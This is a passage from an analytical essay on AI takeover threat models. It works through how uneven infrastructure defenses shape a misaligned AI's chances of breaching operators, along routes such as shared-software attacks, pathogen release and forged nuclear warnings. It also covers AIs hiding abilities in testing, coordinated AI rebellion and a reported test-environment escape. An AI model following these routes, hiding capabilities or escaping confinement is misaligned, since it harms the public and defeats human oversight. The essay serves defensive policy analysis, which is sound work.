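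The AI has about a 4% chance of failing against every operator (0.99⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰), so it has a 96% chance of breaching at least one. If all 100 operators were strong, its chance of breaching at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

If all 100 operators were strong, the chance of at least one breach would be 63%, and replacing one with a weak operator would raise it to 70%. With ten weak operators the chance is 96%, and fixing one of them would lower it only to 95%, because the AI would still have nine others to try. To keep the chance below 5%, each of the 100 would need a breach probability of about 0.05%, a twentieth of what the strong operators have.

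If the AI must breach at least 60 operators, its chance of success is below 1 in 10⁸⁰, because even if it breached all ten weak ones, it would still need 50 strong ones. Weak operators matter more at lower thresholds. They raise the chance of at least five breaches from 0.3% to 15%, making it about 45 times as high. If the AI must breach one particular strong operator, such as the only company able to restart the grid, weak operators make no difference and its chance stays at 1%.

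Operators are not fully independent, however, because many run the same software. Suppose the 90 strong operators all use one product, which is their only source of risk. There is a 1% chance that the AI finds a flaw that works against all 90, and otherwise it breaches none. Each operator's risk is still 1%, so checking them one at a time would reveal no change.

| What the AI must breach | All 100 strong, independent | Ten weak, all independent | Ten weak, 90 strong with a shared flaw |
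|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operator | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| At least five | 0.3% | 15% | 4% |
| At least 60 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1% |
| One named strong operator | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The shared product makes small numbers of breaches less likely and a mass breach far more likely. The last column is the main concern for a takeover that requires disabling much of a country's infrastructure at once, and the ten weak operators have almost no effect on it.

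Patching can still prevent the mass breach. If 50 of the 90 operators install a fix before the attack, the AI can breach at most the other 40 and the ten weak operators. That makes 50, short of the 60 it needs. When an attack must breach a minimum number of operators to succeed, how quickly ordinary defenders patch can therefore matter more than how weak the weakest are.

CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 gives some idea of how large a shared failure can be, although by Microsoft's estimate it crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines. An attacker could cause more damage by targeting a more common product and keeping the machines from recovering, but would have to find a flaw they could exploit on many different configurations.

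### Whom would an AI have to overcome?

Writers on AI takeover make different assumptions about the AI's opponents. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers a conflict between AIs and all of humanity. He argues that the AIs wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to take over. He thinks civilization would be in serious trouble if they had roughly human skills, were about as numerous as people and wanted to disempower humanity.

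Weak defenders matter most when an AI is fairly capable but would lose a direct confrontation, because footholds, stolen money and surprise might make up for its disadvantage. A population of AIs that could defeat the strongest governments wouldn't need to exploit weak defenders.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) expects other AIs to be the main obstacle to a takeover. He describes a future where AI systems run factories and data centers, write most code, and do most of the work of law enforcement and war. One misbehaving AI would usually fail in that world, because other AIs would oppose it or report it to people. But developers train many systems in similar ways, so those systems might all have the same fault.

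Christiano compares the situation to a coup. Rebelling is a losing strategy for each AI as long as it expects the others to side with humans, but becomes attractive if it expects them to rebel too. A war or another shock could weaken human control enough to make rebellion attractive, and early defections could persuade more systems to join.

That makes it a threshold case in which the attackers recruit from among the defenders. A country with poor monitoring could matter because the first defections could go unanswered there. But an early failure there could also warn everyone else. Asked about a takeover that began in a country such as North Korea, Christiano said local failures could be valuable evidence. He worried that developers would merely train their systems not to repeat the failures they had noticed, which might teach the systems to wait for a bigger opportunity. He also said he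 would be surprised if AIs took over a whole country first.

In early 2023 Christiano thought humanity would probably be fine if every deep learning system turned against it at once. That judgment needs updating because AI now does much more of the world's work, but he was right that the outcome depends on how much people have handed over to AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Much of the older literature imagined a single superintelligent AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world. Carlsmith thinks a very rapid advance in AI could produce such a system. But he points out that by then, somewhat weaker AIs would have improved cybersecurity and tested the systems for monitoring AI, and rival companies would have powerful models of their own.

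Yet relying on those other AIs is risky. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which people keep power only because AIs choose not to seize it, or because active efforts to restrict the AIs' options succeed. He thinks such conditions will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI.

In his account, an AI compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. It considers the chance of success, what it would gain, what it would have to do along the way and how bad failure would be. A weak defender can raise the chance of success. It can also let the AI avoid doing something it is reluctant to do. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might not be willing to deceive an operator's staff, but it could get into a controller that has no password without lying.

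### Four routes to a takeover

A weak defender can matter a great deal on one route to takeover and very little on another. On most routes, its importance also changes partway through, because starting a disaster is easier than gaining irreversible control.

| Route | Step where one weak defender may be enough | What the AI must still overcome | Case for the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pathogen | Getting someone to make or release it | Governments and groups that isolate themselves and recover | Strongest-defender |
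| Attack through shared software | Entering a supplier's network | Enough operators at once, for long enough | Threshold |
| Seizure of military force | Deceiving one nuclear-armed state | The strongest armed forces that remain | Strongest-defender |
| Gradual accumulation of resources | Finding shelter or a first source of money | Enough of the world's computing power and industry | Threshold |

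Preventing the release of a pathogen is a weakest-link problem, because an AI would need only one laboratory or helper willing to do what the others refuse. Ending an outbreak can be one too. Smallpox was still spreading naturally in Somalia in 1977, after every other country had eliminated it. But to gain lasting control, the AI would also have to disable the governments and companies that could fight back, including those that sealed themselves off early.

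Isolation can work for a while. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had almost no community spread of Covid-19 for most of the following 17 months. But it could still import fuel and medicine, which might be impossible in a pandemic bad enough to threaten civilization. Vaccine development follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, because one successful laboratory can protect the world if factories and transport still function.

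Poor security at one software supplier could give an AI access to thousands of customers' systems. It would then need to keep enough of those systems out of action to stop people from organizing a response. The AI has to carry out more separate attacks if countries use different products or can run services by hand.

An AI that captured a small army's drones could do local damage, but a larger army could destroy the drones. To rule by force, the AI would have to defeat or capture the strongest armed forces. Nuclear weapons could make this easier, because the AI could use a forged warning to trick one nuclear-armed state into attacking another, which could cripple two of the strongest defenders. But such a war might also destroy the power stations and data centers the AI needs.

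A weak state could shelter an AI while it was small, but most of the chips and factories the AI would need to grow are elsewhere. In Christiano's scenario, the countries most at risk are those that have handed the most work to AI, which would mostly be rich ones. A country that adopts AI late might be badly defended against hackers but harder for AIs to take over from within, because people still run its courts and power stations. It could not stay safe for long, though, if its richer trading partners lost control of their economies.

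### When better tools help attackers

AI improves both attack and defense, but the two effects may not cancel out. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) predicts that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high.

In the software version, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, with neither number above *N*. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is

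*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. As the defender finds nearly all of them, fewer remain for the attacker, however hard it searches. If both sides find the same number, *S* peaks when each has found half the flaws.

A wall that covers half a border offers much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can go around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line, which Germany bypassed through Belgium in 1940.

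Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a program repaired as a single defender, and they don't compare rich organizations with poor ones. But their formula can be applied to one organization at a time, counting its own configuration mistakes and forgotten machines as flaws. Suppose a utility and a bank each have 100 such weaknesses. Attackers put more effort into the bank because it is worth more, and in both places the attacker and the defender find equal numbers. Then an AI tool doubles what everyone finds:

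| Defender | Found by each side before | Left for the attacker before | Found by each side after | Left for the attacker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Bank | 45 | About 25 | 90 | 9 |

The same tool leaves the bank much safer and the utility in more danger. Without the tool, the utility would be only slightly worse off, with 18 weaknesses that attackers could use instead of 16. A program that doubles a poor defender's effort may therefore achieve little unless it brings the defender close to full coverage.

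Small defenders have an advantage in that they may have far fewer weaknesses to cover. A waterworks with a dozen controllers can put passwords on all of them in a few days, while a bank with hundreds of thousands of machines may never find every forgotten server. The formula is no reason to give up on small defenders, but it does suggest fully securing some of them before starting on the rest.

The result requires that a defender can hold any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. Each interceptor can miss, and a ship can't surround itself with interceptors without their getting in one another's way, so larger numbers on both sides just mean more hits on the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result can't be assumed to hold for such attacks.

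The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders repair whatever they find, though poor defenders often fail to do so. On the other hand, AI tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already repaired.

### How weak defenders endanger strong ones

Even in a strongest-defender case, an AI might reach the strong defender through a weak one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator has a 1% chance of being breached directly but lets a small maintenance company log in to its network. The company has a 20% chance of being breached, and an intruder there has a one-in-four chance of getting into the operator's network. This path adds a 5% risk, for a total of about 6%. The operator could spend heavily on its own network and still face most of that risk.

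Failures can also spread without further hacking. A data center may depend on cooling water from a small utility, and a hospital may depend on a payment company it has never inspected. An AI that understood these connections better than the operators could pick the few weak points with the widest effects. After a large attack, many operators would also need the same contractors and spare parts.

Varian also gives a simple model of a contest between an attacker and a defender. If the defender's cost of effort is low compared with what it stands to lose, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the better ratio of cost to benefit, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A utility that counts only its own losses would have little reason to spend much, while an AI that needed that utility for a takeover would value it very highly.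 Protecting such a utility therefore probably requires money or rules from someone who also counts the losses to others.

Varian also finds that in weakest-link situations, making people pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. A better rule is to set a standard of care and make people pay only if they fall below it. For utilities, the standard could cover passwords and patches, though a fine does little good if a town can't afford to comply.

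### Isolating, retaliating and rebuilding

Strong defenders don't have to accept the protection level of the weakest, as Brooks argues against Hirshleifer's island example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. A resident with a careless neighbor can build a dyke around all his land instead of only along the shore. If a square island is divided between two people, each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square. A dyke between the neighbors adds the length of one more side, so isolation costs 50% more than relying on a careful neighbor.

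A bank isolates itself in a similar way when it limits what a supplier can reach on its network, as does a country when it prepares to disconnect its power grid from its neighbors'. But in the dyke example, if the neighbor needs only a little help to build a proper dyke, paying for that help is cheaper than building a third side for isolation.

Isolation protects a country less well than a dyke protects the island, because malicious software can get inside before the country cuts its connections. An isolated country may also run short of imported chips, fuel or medicine within months. Even if one well-defended country survives, most people would still live under control they cannot reverse unless that country can free the rest of the world. The strongest-defender case therefore requires a defender that can stop the AI, not just survive it.

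Strong defenders can also retaliate. They can close the AI's cloud accounts, cut power to the data centers it uses and search for its other copies. In Carlsmith's terms, retaliation lowers the AI's chance of success and makes failure worse for the AI. Since every early intrusion risks discovery, an AI might leave the village waterworks alone until it attacks all its targets at once.

Rebuilding matters most in threshold cases, where the AI has to keep many operators down at once. The average number down equals the number disabled per day times the days each takes to recover. An AI that disables 5 operators a day has 10 down at once if each recovers in 2 days, and 100 if each takes 20. It can keep 60 down only if recovery takes at least 12 days. Weak defenders raise the number down in two ways, since they are easier to breach and usually take longer to recover. Backups and spare controllers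 would shorten recovery even at operators that can't keep an intruder out.

All of these responses assume that the strong defenders' own AI systems don't take part in the attack. A government will probably use AI to watch its networks, trace intruders and plan repairs. If three strong governments had independent defenses, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If all three relied on the same misaligned model, that chance could be 1%, as with the 90 operators that shared a flaw. If a takeover must defeat every strong defender, a fault they all share may be more dangerous than any number of towns whose systems have no passwords.

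## How should takeover requirements be stated when defenses are uneven?

The capabilities an AI would need to shut down 60 water and power operators depend on those operators' defenses. It may need abilities that no system has yet if all of them run the newest defensive models, but last year's model might be enough if many still use factory passwords. Published claims about takeover often describe the AI in detail and barely mention the defenses it would face.

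### Three baselines

The simplest baseline assumes that defenders keep their current passwords, patches and staff, without defensive AI, while the attacker improves. This assumption is convenient because analysts can study those defenses directly, but it is already out of date. Firefox updates in 2026 included fixes for flaws that an AI had found.

At the other extreme, every defender has near-frontier AI, meaning a model in daily use that is only a few months behind the best one. This may be true in some later year, but in 2026 only about a fifth of American firms used AI for any purpose.

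A dated mixture gives the share of defenders at each level on a stated day. Suppose an AI at the frontier must disable 60 of 100 operators, and can breach any operator whose defensive tools are more than 12 months behind it. (These numbers and those in the table are invented.)

| Baseline | Operators within 6 months of the frontier | Operators 18 months behind | Operators with no defensive AI | Operators the AI can breach |
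|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive AI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Near-frontier AI everywhere | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture on January 1, 2028 | 20 | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The same AI looks unstoppable in the first row and harmless in the second. In the mixture, it can breach 20 more operators than it needs to succeed. If a program moved 25 operators from 18 months behind the frontier to within 12 months of it, the AI could breach only 55 and would fail.

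The choice of baseline also determines whether the requirement is absolute or relative. If defenses never improve, takeover requires a fixed level of skill, which AI progress will probably surpass eventually. Overcoming near-frontier defenses requires a lead over the defenders, and general AI progress doesn't provide one because the defenders' models improve too. Bernardi and colleagues similarly distinguish policies aimed at an absolute level of capability from those aimed at relative performance. A mixed baseline includes both requirements, since some operators keep up with the frontier while others stopped improving years ago.

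### What published analyses assume

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress whose darker ending is a takeover. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. This is in effect the baseline without defensive AI. He adds that his arguments get stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

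Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, doubts that defenses will appear in time. He replied in the forum thread *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* before reading Vitalik Buterin's post, so he was addressing the general idea that defensive AI should stay ahead. He asked why, if that is true, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and added that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in preemptive defenses.

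This dispute is largely about how long defenses take to spread. Buterin is right that defenses will keep improving, and the Firefox repairs reached users who only had to accept an update. Yudkowsky's example is a defense that nobody had built, whereas small utilities have yet to install many defenses that already exist.

Other writers make this choice less explicitly. Karnofsky describes a conflict between AIs and all of humanity, which is close to the baseline without defensive AI because no AI helps the human side. Christiano describes a future where AI systems do most of the work of law enforcement and war, which is closer to the baseline where everyone has near-frontier AI.

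*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several such arguments. According to the review, Carlsmith's 2024 analysis focuses on three properties of AI systems: advanced capabilities, agentic planning (making and carrying out plans) and strategic awareness (understanding what those plans would do in the real world). Another argument in the review is that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, but it doesn't specify what defenses that AI would face.

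Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, found that definitions of loss of control differ on how intelligent the AI must be. Some writers refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine." Some of this disagreement may be about defenses, since a machine capable enough to overcome a town hall's defenses may fail against an intelligence agency's. Stix and colleagues avoid the problem by setting no capability threshold and looking instead at where people deploy an AI, which resources it can reach and what it has permission to do.

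OpenAI does specify the target in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. One way for a model to qualify is to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The definition therefore covers only strong defenders, and it doesn't fix which year's standards count as "hardened". A network hardened to 2024 standards may be easy to enter in 2027, so two evaluators could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is Critical.

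Britain's National Cyber Security Centre comes closer to giving a dated mixture. In December 2026 its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely," compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). His statement includes a date, a population and a rough probability, but it doesn't specify the share, which could be 2% or 40%.

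### When the adaptation buffer is zero

Toner's adaptation buffer exists because most attackers get a new capability later than frontier developers do. Haigh uses an estimate of four to six months for criminals who rely on open-weight models. If the attacker is the frontier model itself, it already has the capability, so there is no buffer and a utility with a diffusion lag of 30 months is exposed for the full 30 months.

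Developers usually have a model before any outside defender does, which adds to the difficulty. While GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. OpenAI therefore had the model's hacking skills before ordinary defenders could use them, although a rival developer may have had something comparable.

Toner considers whether defenders could use the newest models against less advanced attackers, for example GPT-6-level defense against GPT-5-level hacking. She thinks this can partly work in some cases. But defenders would have no stronger model to use against a misaligned frontier model. Another copy of that model would be just as capable and might have the same fault. Defenders would have to rely on a rival's model, an older one, or protections that use no AI.

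Even with a zero buffer, an attack may not come on the first day, because the developer can confine the model and the model may wait for a better opportunity. A delay gives defenders time to catch up with that model, but by then its developer may have trained a successor with the same fault and a new lead over defenses.

Confinement may also be weaker than it looks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces accidents to failures of control. One hazard it identifies is that a developer may underestimate a model, because new abilities have emerged or the model hid abilities during testing, and so rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. The developer's own defenses would then lag behind AI capabilities, as they do for governments and infrastructure operators that are slow to adopt defensive AI.

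Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defense, and an intrusion during a test is not necessarily an attempt to take control. Still, the incident makes it risky to assume that confining a model will give outside defenders months to prepare.

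Forecasting is the other way to gain time. Toner starts the buffer when society can clearly foresee a capability, even if no model has it yet. If the utility with a 30-month lag used a forecast to start preparing six months before the capability arrived, it would be exposed for 24 months.

Such forecasts can be badly wrong. Britain's AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first try.

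### How far behind is 18 months?

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months.

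If task length doubles every *T* months, a defender whose tools are *L* months old is *L*/*T* doublings behind, so the newest model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as the defender's tools can. An 18-month lag is 2.25 doublings, or a factor of about 4.8, at the slower rate of one doubling every 8 months, and 3.8 doublings, or a factor of about 14, at the faster rate of one every 4.7 months. AISI's revision therefore tripled the estimated gap within three months, although the defender's lag was the same.

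| Doubling time | Basis | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 18 months | Gap after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 2.4 times | 14 times | About 200 times |
| 4 months | AISI's reading of METR's software tasks | 2.8 times | 23 times | About 500 times |

The last row comes from a broader set of software tasks that METR uses, for which AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months when it excludes Mythos Preview. For AISI's own cyber tasks, excluding any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which makes the 18-month gap equivalent to a factor of 12 to 21.

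Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends. In May the institute could not tell whether this was a one-time jump or a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and the two models almost always completed the six that take an expert eight hours or more. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wrote in December that it had no evidence the acceleration would slow down.

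A criminal using an open-weight model four to six months behind the frontier is only 12 to 14 months ahead of a defender with an 18-month lag. A misaligned frontier model is the full 18 months ahead. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the formula implies that the criminal's model can handle tasks 6 to 8 times as long as the defender's can, compared with 14 times for the misaligned model.

### Why task length is not attack strength

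A model that can complete tasks 14 times as long won't breach 14 times as many networks. Some targets stop older models completely, but newer ones breach them reliably. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Other targets take no skill to breach, such as a controller without a password, which is as open to a model from 2024 as to one from 2028.

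Task length is also a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. The AI security company Irregular sorts its hacking challenges by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a higher success rate on hard challenges (39%) than on medium ones (30%). The rate was 63% on easy challenges, and the model solved none in the top category, "elite."

Tests leave out much of what makes real attacks fail. AISI's task suite consists of self-contained exercises. Zero Energy is more realistic, but it had no staff or AI responding to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login credentials. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work to reach. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

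The test also understates the danger in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports an observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI also thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' results. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so cost would hardly stop an attacker from trying the same attack on thousands of companies.

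The doubling calculation therefore shows that the same lag leaves a larger gap when AI improves faster, but it can't give the probability that an attack on a particular operator will succeed.

### A form for takeover claims

A complete claim about a takeover requirement would include seven items: the AI's capability, its route, the outcome, the date, the share of defenders at each level, the dependencies between them, and a probability. The table applies this form to Karnofsky's claim about a conflict between AIs and humanity. The right-hand column is an illustration with invented numbers, and Karnofsky has not endorsed it.

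| Entry | Karnofsky's claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Roughly human skills, with about as many AIs as people | The same |
| Route | Not fixed | Break into infrastructure operators and keep them down until governments can't organize a response |
| Outcome | Humanity loses power | AIs gain control that humans cannot reverse |
| Date | None | January 1, 2028 |
| Defenders | All of humanity, with no AI on its side | 20% of operators within 6 months of the frontier, 45% 18 months behind, 35% with no defensive AI |
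| Dependencies | None given | No defensive tool runs on the attackers' own model, and no single flaw opens more than 30% of operators |
| Probability | "Serious trouble" | 20–40% if the AIs try |

A takeover requirement needs to state capability and date separately, because AIs with the same skills would meet different defenses in 2028 and 2035. These AIs might breach most infrastructure operators, but their probability of takeover is well below 100% because the strongest governments could still cut power to the AIs' data centers or restore services faster than the AIs disable them.

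A takeover requirement should also specify the outcome, because "loss of control" alone could mean a week-long outage or human extinction. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into minor deviations, severe events that people can still contain, and a "strict" form in which humanity becomes extinct. They leave human disempowerment out of their scope, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless has no clear place in their scheme.

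Whoever fills in the shares must also choose whether to count people or operators. Most American water systems are small, so a program that protects only the largest utilities could cover half the population but very few operators. The share of people matters more if the AI plans to cause as much hardship as possible, while the number of operators is the better measure if it only needs footholds.

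Rewriting the claim this way lets critics say which part they dispute. One might accept every entry except the dependencies, arguing that many operators use the same cloud provider. Another might think that far more operators will have caught up by 2028, and surveys could eventually settle that question.

### Is the mixture too uncertain to use?

Nobody knows what share of defenders actually use defensive AI. Official statistics barely record it, and future adoption is even harder to estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, describes loss-of-control risk assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science." A table of guessed shares could make a claim about takeover requirements look better supported than it is.

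An analyst who doesn't state what share of defenders have AI still assumes one, such as 0% if the analysis gives AI to no defenders or 100% if it gives AI to all of them. Both figures are precise, but they are almost certainly wrong for any year in the near future.

A rough range is often enough to judge whether a takeover would succeed. In the example with 100 operators, the AI fails only if more than 40 are within 12 months of the frontier. If the estimate is between 5 and 25, the AI succeeds anywhere in that range, so a better estimate isn't needed. A range of 30 to 50 includes the threshold, so the outcome is uncertain and the number is worth investigating further.

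The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. A claim with an expiry date suits this situation because people can act on it now and replace it when it expires. Haigh already advises organizations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

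The probability entry will usually be the weakest. An author with no basis for a number should leave it blank and explain why, since the other six entries are still useful without it.

### Does slow adoption protect anyone?

A more serious objection is that defensive AI could itself be misaligned. Suppose one model guards most of a country's utilities. It has information about their networks and permission to change settings, so it doesn't need to break in. A town that never installed it would be out of its reach, at least by that route.

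Stix and colleagues define a "state of vulnerability" as a condition in which advanced AI systems have enough access, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI into increasingly critical settings. Each utility that lets a model run its pumps adds to the access AI already has.

However, their definition also includes systems that *could independently acquire* this access. Slow adoption reduces the access people give to an AI, but it also leaves operators poorly defended and therefore easier for an AI to break into.

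In the earlier example, the program for 25 lagging operators cut the number the AI could breach from 80 to 55. If the program installed the attacker's own model, the number would return to 80, which is no worse than having no program. If the 20 strongest operators installed that model too, the AI would control or be able to breach all 100. Caution is therefore most valuable at operators that an AI would otherwise struggle to breach, such as a plant whose controls have no outside connection.

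This count leaves out the advantage an installed AI gets from authorized access, which lets it act everywhere at once without setting off alarms. Even the 25 lagging operators would therefore lose some warning. Limiting permissions reduces that danger, and Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the access its task requires. But even a tool that only reads code could give bad advice or deliberately fail to report a flaw, so someone has to check its work with a different model or by hand.

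Using more than one model also helps, but in this example it isn't enough by itself. If the 25 operators were split between two unrelated models and one turned out to be the attacker, the AI could reach 67 or 68 operators, still more than the 60 it needs. If ten of the 35 operators with no defensive AI also disconnected their controllers from outside networks and ran them on site, the AI could reach at most 58 and would fail, even with its own model installed at about half the operators in the program.
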